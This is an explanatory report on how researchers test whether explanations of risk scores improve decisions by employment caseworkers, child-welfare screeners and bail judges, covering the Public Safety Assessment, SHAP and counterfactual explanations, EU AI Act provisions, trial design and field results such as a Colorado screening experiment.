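# Real-world studies of explainable AI with caseworkers and judges

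## What are caseworkers and judges shown, and what is an explanation supposed to do?

Explainable AI refers to methods for showing people why a computer model produced a particular output. Public agencies and courts are among its main intended users, because their staff make decisions that can take away a person's income, custody of a child or liberty, and some now see a risk score when they decide. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome is for one person, such as staying out of work for a year or missing a court date. An explanation is information shown with the score about why the model produced it. An official, the public employee who handles the case, still makes the decision.

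A score and an explanation can each change what an official does, but many studies cited as evidence about explanations tested only a score. The relevant comparison is between officials who see a score with an explanation and officials who see the same score without one.

### Three decisions

A counsellor at a public employment service has to judge whether a newly registered jobseeker will soon find work or become long-term unemployed, usually defined as a year or more without a job. The counsellor typically has a registration form, an employment history and a short interview, with other clients waiting. Training places and intensive support are scarce, so the judgment affects who gets them early. At or soon after registration, a model scores the jobseeker by comparing them with past jobseekers whose outcomes the service knows.

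Child-welfare screening begins when someone, perhaps a teacher or a relative, calls or writes to report suspected abuse or neglect. A screener, often with a supervisor, decides whether the agency will send an investigator. They have usually not met the family, and they work from the report and whatever the agency's records hold about the people named. They must decide quickly because a child may be in danger. A risk score condenses the records into one number, which the team weighs against the allegation.

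Both tasks are what *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) calls early warning systems, in which a model ranks people by predicted risk and the agency acts on as many as its capacity allows. In one mental-health programme it describes, staff could reach only 200 people at a time. The official decides whether to accept the prediction for each person and, if so, which form of help to give.

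The third decision is made by a judge, who decides after an arrest in the United States whether the defendant goes home before trial, with or without conditions such as money bail, or stays in jail. The academic article *Public safety assessment* links the speed of these decisions with incomplete information and wide discretion. Courts give judges the risk scores before or during the hearing, but judges also see information that the tool doesn't record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, gives remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of these case-specific cues, and distinguishes them from noise such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. An official who departs from a score may be using such cues or reacting to noise, and the decision alone doesn't show which.

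### How the Public Safety Assessment produces a score

Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool for scoring defendants before trial. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which publishes the tool's official guides. Only about half of those records were usable. The rest were incomplete or concerned people the court had detained, and nobody can observe whether a detained person would have missed a hearing.

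From nine facts about the defendant, the tool predicts whether they will miss a court date (known as failure to appear), whether the police will arrest them again before the case ends, and whether such an arrest will be for a violent offence. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the facts used for each prediction.

| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | yes | only if 20 or younger with a current violent offence |
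| Current violent offence | | | yes |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | yes | yes | yes |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | as "any conviction" | yes | as "any conviction" |
| Prior felony conviction | as "any conviction" | yes | as "any conviction" |
| Prior violent conviction | | yes | yes |
| Missed court date in past 2 years | yes | yes | |
| Missed court date more than 2 years ago | yes | | |
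| Prior sentence to incarceration | | yes | |

Each fact gets a whole number of points for each outcome it helps predict. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the number of points depends on how strongly the fact is related to the outcome, and race, ethnicity and geography are excluded as inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the developers probably fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded its odds ratios to the nearest integer. An odds ratio is the number by which a fact multiplies the odds of the outcome. The points for failure to appear and for new arrest are added up separately, and each total is converted to a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The points for violence instead determine whether a flag is present.

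This arithmetic is simple and public. The review found that most instruments in use are of this older actuarial kind, and identified only one deployed tool based on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. Researchers designed many explanation methods for models too complicated to read, but a judge with the PSA's point tables could work out by hand why a defendant scored 5. Few judges will have time to do this in a hearing. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) recommends that the report to the court list the results for the individual factors and express the scores as a likelihood of success. That list gives the judge the inputs but not their weights.

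The scores are also far from certain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, that found values for the area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. This is the chance that the tool ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Each jurisdiction writes its own grid to translate the two scores, which run from 1 to 6, into a level of supervision. The grid is now called a Release Conditions Matrix and was earlier called a Decision-Making Framework. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a defendant with the lowest score on both scales falls in risk level 1, one with a 6 for failure to appear falls in level 5, and the violence flag moves a defendant up one level. Local officials choose these pairings, which reflect policy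 and budgets as well as prediction.

APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves detention out of the grid because state and federal law determine who is eligible for detention, and the matrix applies only after the judge has decided on release. But *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes a New Jersey framework whose instructions recommended "no release" for murder charges regardless of the scores. According to the guide, many places add such rules because someone with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low. APPR expects the judge to weigh the charge, information from the prosecutor, defence and victims, and the defendant's work, family and housing.

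Explaining the score therefore explains only part of the recommendation. The sheet puts a defendant in level 4 partly because of the defendant's record and partly because of where a committee chose to set the cutoffs between levels.

### Two explanations of one score

Marta, an invented jobseeker, is 54, has no vocational certificate, was unemployed for eight of the past 24 months, holds a driving licence and lives in a district with many vacancies. The employment service's model estimates her risk of long-term unemployment at 58%. The average client scores 30%, and the service labels anyone at 50% or above "high risk".

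A feature attribution lists the facts that raised or lowered a score, and by how much. Marta's might look like this:

| Starting point or fact | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average client | 30 |
| Age 54 | +14 |
| Eight months of earlier unemployment | +12 |
| No vocational certificate | +9 |
| Driving licence | −4 |
| District with many vacancies | −3 |
| **Marta's score** | **58** |

The column adds up to the score, and it has to. If $p(x)$ is the predicted risk for a person with facts $x$, $\phi_0$ the average prediction and $\phi_i$ the share credited to fact $i$, then

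$$p(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n .$$

Credit is hard to divide when the effect of one fact depends on another. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses a rule from cooperative game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each fact with its average effect on the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 30% when all of Marta's facts are averaged over other clients, 40% when only her age is filled in, 38% when only her earlier unemployment is, and 56% when both are. Age then adds 10 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, for an average of 14. Earlier unemployment adds 8 or 16, for an average of 12. The other three facts in this example add the same amount in any order.

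The figures depend on the comparison group. If Marta were compared only with clients in their fifties, most of the 14 points attributed to her age would disappear and the starting point would rise, but her score would still be 58%.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the inputs that would have changed the model's output. For Marta it could read: "With a vocational certificate, the score would have been 47% and the label would not have been 'high risk'." Yacoby and colleagues give the general form:

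$$\operatorname{argmin}_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' .$$

Here $x$ is the person's actual record, $f$ is the system that turns a record into an output (for Marta, the label), and $y'$ is the output the system did not give. Among all the altered records $x'$ that would receive $y'$, the formula picks the one closest to $x$, where $d$ measures the distance.

The designer has to choose $d$, and the choice affects which counterfactuals count as closest. Suppose that Marta's score would also have dropped below 50% if she had been 40 years old, or if she had never been unemployed before. Each of these changes one fact, as the certificate does. A distance that only counts changed facts treats all three as equally close, so the designer must decide whether a certificate is a smaller change than a 14-year difference in age. Designers generally aim for counterfactuals that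 change few facts and change them slightly.

Both explanations describe the model, not the causes of long-term unemployment. The 14 points for age could reflect employers turning away older applicants or the trades older clients used to work in, and the attribution would look the same either way. The counterfactual shows that a record with a certificate gets a lower score, but not whether a course would get Marta hired sooner, since past clients with certificates may have differed from her in other ways. Amarasinghe and colleagues concede that explanations are "not truly causal", though they still expect the listed factors to help an experienced caseworker choose among forms of support. Judges in the study by Yacoby and colleagues had a more basic misunderstanding, at first taking the hypothetical changes in counterfactuals for real changes to the defendant.

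### What explanations are expected to do, and for whom

People most often hope that explanations will expose errors. Amarasinghe and colleagues give an example of why officials need help spotting them. If 5% of homes contain lead hazards and a model's picks are right 30% of the time, the model is far better than random inspection but still wrong about seven in ten of the homes it picks. An official who sees that a prediction rests on something irrelevant can override it, meaning decide against the system's recommendation. Marta's counsellor might learn in the interview that the eight months were parental leave, wrongly coded. Because the attribution assigns 12 points to that entry, the counsellor can see that the mistake matters, and could not have told this from the 58% alone.

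Explanations might also help officials correct for bias. Yacoby and colleagues imagine a defendant whom the tool rates high risk only because of a prior felony conviction, which non-white defendants are more likely to have. A counterfactual explanation would show the judge that the rating depends on that conviction, and the judge might then ask what the felony was and lower the risk estimate if it was not violent. But they also note that explanations could introduce bias if a judge reacts to them differently depending on the defendant's race.

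Once an official has accepted the score, an explanation may guide what they do next. A pupil can be at risk of not finishing school because of one difficult course, bullying or the bus timetable, and each calls for a different response. This use depends most on reading the explanation as causal, so it is where a purely predictive explanation can most easily mislead.

Another aim is trust, meaning an official's attitude towards the system. Amarasinghe and colleagues separate the trust that leads a policymaker to adopt a model from the trust that leads a caseworker to act on one prediction. Neither kind is worth having unless the system is trustworthy. Reliance, meaning what the official does with the advice, is what matters for the person being scored. It is appropriate when the official follows good advice and overrides bad advice. An explanation that made counsellors follow every score more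 readily would raise trust but could make decisions worse.

The last expected benefit, support for appeals, is meant for the person affected by the decision rather than the official. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without knowing why it was made. They need to check the facts and learn what they could change, so Marta has no use for a counterfactual in which her label changes because she is 40. An official has many cases, only minutes for each, and must decide whether to believe a particular score. The same counterfactual may be quite useful to Marta's counsellor because it shows how heavily the label depends on age. Evidence that an explanation helps one of these groups is therefore only weak evidence that it helps the other.

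### What EU law requires

European Union law also treats the two audiences separately. The main provision for officials is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", and to "disregard, override or reverse" that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming that bias in the statute and interpret the duty to enable awareness of it as falling on the system's provider. Article 14 does not prescribe any particular kind of explanation, such as a feature attribution or a counterfactual.

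Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly and adversely affects them. The current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, lets them obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The deployer, for instance the employment service, must explain the decision and the system's part in it, but need not give a full account of how the model reached its score.

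Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an equivalent right for automated decision-making, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this overshadows the newer right, which may have limited practical effect. However, Article 86 expressly covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output", which includes a caseworker's decision based on a score.

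As of December 2026, the oversight duties do not yet apply to these uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers public benefits and the courts. High-risk systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. Its force before December 2027 is still doubtful, because the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed.

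It is also unclear whether some systems count as high-risk. In the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system that assesses and prioritises applications for unemployment support is high-risk, but one that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable services is not. A score like Marta's, which steers counselling and training, lies somewhere between the two. For courts, the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page lists tools that draft judgments or select precedents, but no pretrial risk score.

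## How do researchers measure whether an explanation improved a decision?

To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare three groups of decisions: those officials make alone, those they make with the score, and those they make with the score and an explanation. Suppose an employment service tries this with the model that scored Marta. It asks counsellors to predict which clients will become long-term unemployed and checks the predictions a year later.

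| What the counsellor sees | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Case file | 62% |
| Case file and score | 70% |
| Case file, score and explanation | 71% |

The score raised accuracy by 8 points, and the explanation added 1. Researchers who left out the middle group, which saw only the score, would report that "explainable AI" raised accuracy by 9 points, and most readers would attribute that gain to the explanation. Leaving out that group can also hide harm. If the counsellors with explanations had been right only 67% of the time, the explanation would have lowered accuracy by 3 points, but a study with only the first and last groups would still have shown a gain of 5.

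Researchers don't use the results of officials who work alone to calculate an explanation's added effect, but an agency needs those results to decide whether to use the system at all. For example, an explanation might repair half the damage done by a bad score. Its added effect would be positive, but the agency ought to switch the system off because decisions would still be worse than without it.

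Researchers need many decisions to detect a small effect. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), detecting a rise from 62% to 70% requires about 550 decisions in each group, and detecting a rise from 70% to 71% requires about 33,000. With 300 decisions in each group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more. If a study of that size finds "no significant difference" between showing a score alone and showing it with an explanation, the result rules out a large benefit from the explanation, but a smaller one is still possible.

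*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) did not test predictions shown without explanations. The system predicts low blood oxygen during an operation and shows a feature attribution with each prediction. Five anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk, unaided for about half of the cases and with the system's risk and explanation for the rest. With the system, the area under the curve for their estimates rose from 0.60 to 0.76 for predictions made at the start of an operation, and from 0.66 to 0.78 for predictions about the next five minutes.

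The model alone reached 0.83 and 0.81. A doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the model's number would therefore have beaten the doctors in the study, and their improvement is what we would expect if they had only moved towards that number. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) accept the result as good evidence for the system as a whole but find in it "no evidence for the incremental utility of explanations themselves".

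### Randomising by case, by official or by office

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 bail hearings from a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that was randomised by case. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment in even-numbered cases and not in odd-numbered ones. This compares an official alone with an official who has a score, so it can't measure the effect of explanations, but the design would work for them too. Its advantage is that the same person decides cases with and without the score, so one judge's strictness can't be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

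The drawback is spillover, meaning that what the judge sees in one case may affect the next. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score shown in only half the cases, or might guess the score when it is missing. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) work out how spillover affects the result under several assumptions about the judge.

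A judge may follow recommendations more often when she sees them in more of her cases. Suppose she follows 40% of the recommendations that conflict with her own view when she sees them in half her cases, as in the trial, but would follow 60% if she saw them in every case. If following all of them would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points, the trial would measure an effect of 4 points, but using the tool in every case would raise the rate by 6. If the judge can instead act on only a limited number of "high risk" labels and responds less as she sees more of them, the trial would overstate the effect of full adoption because it shows her half as many labels.

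These are mathematical models, which Raji and Liu illustrate by simulating decisions from the Dane County data. Nobody knows whether the real judge behaved as either model describes. The investigators had tested for spillover and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffles the order of the cases but always gives half of them a score, so it can't detect a judge who reacts to the share of cases with scores.

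Explanations probably spill over into the comparison cases more than scores do. A counsellor who has read a hundred feature attributions knows that the model gives heavy weight to age and earlier unemployment, so she can work out the explanation herself when the screen shows only a score. Decisions in the two conditions then become more similar, and the measured effect of adding explanations shrinks towards zero.

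Randomising by counsellor avoids this, since each counsellor sees only one condition. But counsellors differ in skill and optimism, and with ten in each condition, a couple of unusual ones can shift the result. They also talk to each other, so information can pass between conditions. Randomising by office reduces that risk and is closer to how agencies introduce software, with training and a manager's instructions. However, it makes the effective sample much smaller. Clients of the same office share a local labour market and local practices, so each further client from that office adds less new information than a client from elsewhere would.

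Statisticians express the loss as the design effect, the factor by which a trial must grow to make up for randomising whole groups:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC} .$$

Here $m$ is the average number of cases in each office, and ICC, the intracluster correlation coefficient, measures how similar case outcomes are within an office. At an ICC of 0, outcomes in the same office are no more alike than outcomes from different offices, so the trial loses no statistical power by grouping cases by office. At an ICC of 1, every case in an office has the same outcome. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical range for teaching programmes at clinical sites, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. ICCs in welfare offices and courts may differ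 from both ranges.

Suppose an invented trial has eight offices, 300 jobseekers in each, and an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.05 = 15.95. Dividing the 2,400 jobseekers by this gives an effective sample of about 150, far too few to detect even the 8-point effect of the score in the example above. Doubling the number of jobseekers in each office would raise the effective sample only to 155, while doubling the number of offices would raise it to 301. The number of offices therefore matters far more than the number of clients, and a trial of explanations with employment counsellors, discussed in a later section, had just six offices. An analyst who treats the 2,400 jobseekers as independent cases will get a margin of error that is too narrow.

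Many agencies refuse to randomise, so researchers compare decisions before and after a tool is introduced, or between places with and without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 such studies of criminal justice tools. Its reviewers rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias.

### Vignettes, think-aloud sessions and observation

In a vignette experiment, professionals decide written cases, either invented or taken from old files. The researcher can give every counsellor the same client, run all three conditions in an afternoon, and plant a mistake in the score to see who catches it. None of this would be possible or ethical with live cases. But the decisions have no real consequences, such as jail or a lost training place, and the participants know they are being watched. The files are also tidier than real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that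 laboratory participants get the same relevant facts for every case, while judges face a mix of police reports, victim statements and clinical notes. An explanation may look less useful with a tidy one-page file than with that mix of documents, or it may get more attention than a judge in a busy court would give it.

Many laboratory studies use tasks that are even less like the work of public offices. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers and found studies that asked participants to recommend medicines to aliens or count jelly beans. Such tasks need no expertise and give researchers full control, but the results may not carry over to real applications.

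Think-aloud sessions, in which an official works through a few cases while saying what she is thinking, are better at showing why an explanation fails. They can reveal confusion that accuracy figures would miss, such as that of the judges who at first took a counterfactual for a real change to the defendant. But talking may make people more careful than usual, and a handful of participants is too few to show how large an effect is or how common a misreading is.

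Researchers use interviews and office observation to learn whether counsellors open the explanation, whether they look at it before or after making up their minds, and what their manager expects. Without this information, a trial that finds no effect is hard to interpret, because the explanation may have been useless or counsellors may not have read it. Interviews can't establish whether decisions got better, because officials who sincerely describe an explanation as helpful may be deciding no better than before.

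Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations of explanations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | real users, on the real task or a simpler version of it | doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | often laypeople, on a simplified task | people predict what the model will output, given an explanation |
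| Functionally-grounded | nobody | a computer measures a formal property, such as how few facts the explanation uses |

They intend the simpler levels of evaluation to rest on the more demanding ones. Counting the facts in an explanation is a sensible measure only after experiments with people have shown that explanations with fewer facts work better. They also recommend using an explanation written by a human as a baseline, which would be very informative in public agencies. In Marta's case, a short note from an experienced colleague might help her counsellor more than any feature attribution.

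A vignette experiment with judges belongs to the application-grounded level, because Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a simplified task as long as experts do it. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) set four stricter requirements: a real task measured against the organisation's own goals, real data, real users who know the field, and sound inference. Sound inference means enough decisions, the right comparison groups and a valid analysis. The anaesthesiology study used practising doctors and recorded operations but did not meet the requirement for sound inference. Its task was also somewhat artificial, since the researchers picked the cases so that about half of the operations included an episode of low oxygen.

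Amarasinghe and colleagues' own experiment, with professional fraud analysts who review card payments for an online retailer, shows how much the first requirement can affect a study's conclusions. An earlier study of the same work used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent and scored analysts on accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the true rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They replaced accuracy with the share of revenue lost through wrong decisions, because blocking a good customer and letting through a small fraud don't cost the same. They also added placebo explanations. Their conclusions differed sharply from those of the earlier study. The analysts were reviewing past payments, so this was not a field experiment either.

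### Why decision quality is hard to measure

To mark a decision as right or wrong, a researcher has to know what would have happened under the other decision. That is impossible for detained defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty, which arises because the decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe. Researchers can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because judges also detain people for reasons that are not in the record.

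In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem at a small-loans company. When loan officers had approved an applicant whom the algorithm would have refused, the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. When they had refused an applicant whom the algorithm would have approved, there was no loan and therefore no repayment record to check.

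Randomising by case solves part of the problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that such a trial can measure the change in the number of errors, though not the number itself. An invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows how.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, missed court | 140 | 110 |
| Released, came to court | 560 | 550 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 300 | 340 |

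Mistaken releases fell by 30. Because the cases were divided at random, both columns should contain about the same number of people who would have come to court if released. The judge with the score released 10 fewer of these people, and so must have detained 10 more of them. Errors therefore fell by 20 in total, though nobody knows how many of the 300 or 340 people detained would have come to court. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. If detaining someone needlessly is three times as bad as a missed hearing, the 10 extra detentions cancel out the 30 missed hearings avoided. D'Amour points out that the two kinds of error often fall on different people, which is a good reason to state the weights openly.

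The proof assumes that showing a judge the score affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. That assumption fails if the judge tells a defendant about the score and the defendant behaves differently because of it. Explanations make this failure more likely, because officials may well pass them on. A counsellor who shows Marta what raised her score may change how she looks for work, regardless of what help the counsellor then offers. The proof also fails if showing the score in one case affects other cases.

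Without an experiment, researchers can use differences in leniency between judges. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction that does this. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would have detained, so outcomes are available for at least some cases that would otherwise have none.

Another difficulty is omitted payoffs, the aims officials pursue that a prediction leaves out. A judge who sentences someone weighs retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of another offence, so, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue, researchers cannot infer the judge's prediction from the sentence. A counsellor might agree that Marta is at high risk and still give the training place to a younger client who would gain more from it. That would look like a mistake if researchers scored the decision against later unemployment. To address this, researchers can ask officials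 for their prediction separately from their decision, or study decisions where the law narrows the aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of bail judges whom the law allowed to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue in their earlier paper on public policy that an agency with limited places should judge a model by how many of the people it picks need help. An explanation that improved counsellors' predictions about clients near the bottom of the list would raise overall accuracy without changing who gets a place.

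A third obstacle is that clients with high scores often get help, which changes the outcome the score predicted. Of 100 clients with a score of 58%, about 58 would stay out of work for a year without help. If training gets 20 of those into jobs, only 38 remain unemployed, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk and a counsellor who believed it appears to have been wrong. If explanations led counsellors to choose better courses, measured accuracy could fall because more clients found work. Researchers can avoid this by comparing outcomes instead of accuracy, in this case the share of all clients in work after a year under each condition.

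Old data are distorted in the same way. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted an unreasonably low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. These patients routinely got more intensive care, but the model's data didn't include that. A doctor who knows about the extra care can see that the low score is no reason to withhold it, and an explanation that listed asthma as lowering the risk might well alert her. If researchers scored her against those records, her correct decision to override the model could count as an error.

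### Measures of fairness

Most measures of fairness compare error rates between groups. The false positive rate is the share wrongly treated as high risk among people who would not have had the outcome. The false negative rate is the share wrongly treated as low risk among people who would have had it. Decisions satisfy equalised odds if both rates are the same for every group. Predictive parity is a different standard, which requires that people labelled high risk go on to have the outcome equally often in each group.

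The two standards conflict whenever the outcome is more common in one group and the predictions are imperfect. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B would miss court, and a tool catches 80% of them in each group while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. The error rates are equal, but a flag is right 80% of the time in group A (40 correct, 10 wrong) and 50% of the time in group B (16 correct, 16 wrong). A study that reports only one of these measures can find a tool fair when the other would show a gap. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suspect this is true of the literature on pretrial tools, which mostly reports predictive parity.

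Selective labels are a problem here too, because the false positive rate for judges' decisions depends on what detained people would have done if released. Researchers can still use a randomised trial to find out whether needless detentions rose or fell within each group.

Researchers can calculate override rates, the share of recommendations that officials depart from, for each group without outcome data. They should count harsher and more lenient departures separately, because differences between groups can cancel out in a combined rate. If judges overrode the tool to order detention in 15% of cases with Black defendants and 8% of cases with white defendants, that would be a warning sign but not proof of bias, because the judges may have known things about those cases that the tool did not record.

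Vignettes can remove that doubt by holding the rest of the case fixed. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read vignettes about defendants of different social backgrounds, some with an estimated risk of reoffending and some without. With the estimate, the chance of incarceration fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. The judges saw the estimate without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have narrowed or widened the gap.

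### Trust, reliance and the right answer

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching what officials do. The two can differ, since a counsellor may distrust the model but follow it anyway because overriding it means filling in a form. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite experiments in which people's confidence was unrelated to how well they did, and one in which explanations led users to trust a biased model.

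To measure appropriate reliance, researchers must also know whether the advice was right.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Official follows it** | appropriate reliance | over-reliance |
| **Official overrides it** | under-reliance | appropriate reliance |

Suppose 70 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations are right, and two officials rely on the system at the same rate, each following 70 recommendations. The first follows 65 right ones and 5 wrong ones, and makes 90 correct decisions. The second follows 45 right ones and 25 wrong ones, and makes only 50 correct decisions, no better than random guessing. A useful explanation would move officials from the second pattern towards the first, perhaps without changing how often they follow the system.

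The word "right" in the table can mean several things. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, found researchers using "appropriate reliance" to mean agreeing with a system when it is correct, reporting more trust when it is correct, or betting on whichever of the human and the system is better. They also object to grading people by outcomes. Someone who takes an umbrella on a 70% forecast of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry. Similarly, a counsellor who treats Marta as high risk at 58% hasn't necessarily erred if Marta finds a job in March.

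One proposal is to grade a decision against the best one that a perfectly rational person could have made with the information the participants had. This works only if the study gives participants enough information to identify that decision, including how often the outcome occurs, how the score relates to it and how the researchers will weigh each kind of mistake. Say a counsellor must decide whether to offer a training place to a client with a 30% risk. If leaving out someone who needs the place is three times as bad as wasting it, the best rule is to offer it whenever the risk is above 25%, so the counsellor should offer it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the counsellor should not. Participants who aren't told the weights have to guess them, so an answer marked wrong may reflect only a different guess about the weights.

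Much of the evidence is weak by this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI advice. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly in some way, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. This flaw is harder to fix in studies of officials. Laboratory researchers can announce a scoring rule, but an agency often can't; for example, no statute specifies how many missed hearings are as bad as one needless week in jail.

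## What does a risk score change when it comes without an explanation?

Three field experiments have compared decisions on real cases made with and without a risk score. None tested an explanation, so they show only what officials do with a score alone, which is the baseline an explanation has to improve on. The results varied widely. When child-welfare teams in Colorado had the score, children probably ended up safer. Employment caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg shifted their effort in the wrong direction. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the officials who hold bail hearings changed their decisions slightly, but outcomes stayed the same.

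### Child-welfare teams in Colorado

In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to review new reports of child abuse and neglect. They read each allegation aloud, look up the family's history and agree on whether to send an investigator, which they do for about 30% of reports. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial there from November 2020 to March 2022 that covered 4,681 children. For families chosen at random, the team could also look up a risk score for each child. Families who were reported again kept their original assignment, so the teams never had scores for the comparison group.

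The score came from a logistic regression that selects the most useful of several hundred facts, mostly about the household's earlier contact with child-welfare services. It estimates the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. Its area under the curve is 0.76, slightly above the range for pretrial tools. The model does not use race, ethnicity or the allegation under discussion. Workers saw a number from 1 to 20, with the highest score in the household displayed most prominently. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal, and a 20 meant 48%. The screen also showed these percentages in a corner, but the teams seem to have talked only about the score.

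Workers knew what kinds of facts the model used, but they got no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low. Looking up the score was voluntary. The teams' notes record it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available, and some teams may have looked at it without writing it down.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from the whole state rather than the agency's own records, which partly reflect its decisions about whom to investigate. They counted six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the team first discussed the child. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

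| Type of visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six measures of harm fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5% level, including the 21% fall in injury admissions that the paper's abstract highlights. An index that averages the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is significant (p = 0.046). By comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

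The investigators registered the six measures in advance but not a method for combining them, and the result depends somewhat on the method. A plain count of visits in any of the categories fell by 13% (p = 0.100). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60% (p = 0.004), but this analysis was not registered either.

For 11% of the children assigned to the score, the team tried to look it up but the system was temporarily unavailable. These children did no better than the comparison group, which is some evidence that seeing the score made the difference. Overall, the score probably reduced harm, though by an uncertain amount, and nobody has replicated the result. Grimon and Mills cite a trial of a similar tool at another agency (Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022). It found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates but was too small to measure effects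 on children.

The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and the investigation rate was nearly the same at every score, with or without the tool. This makes some sense because state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. The agency also should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring children were already known to the agency, which in the previous year had investigated 30% of those with the top score.

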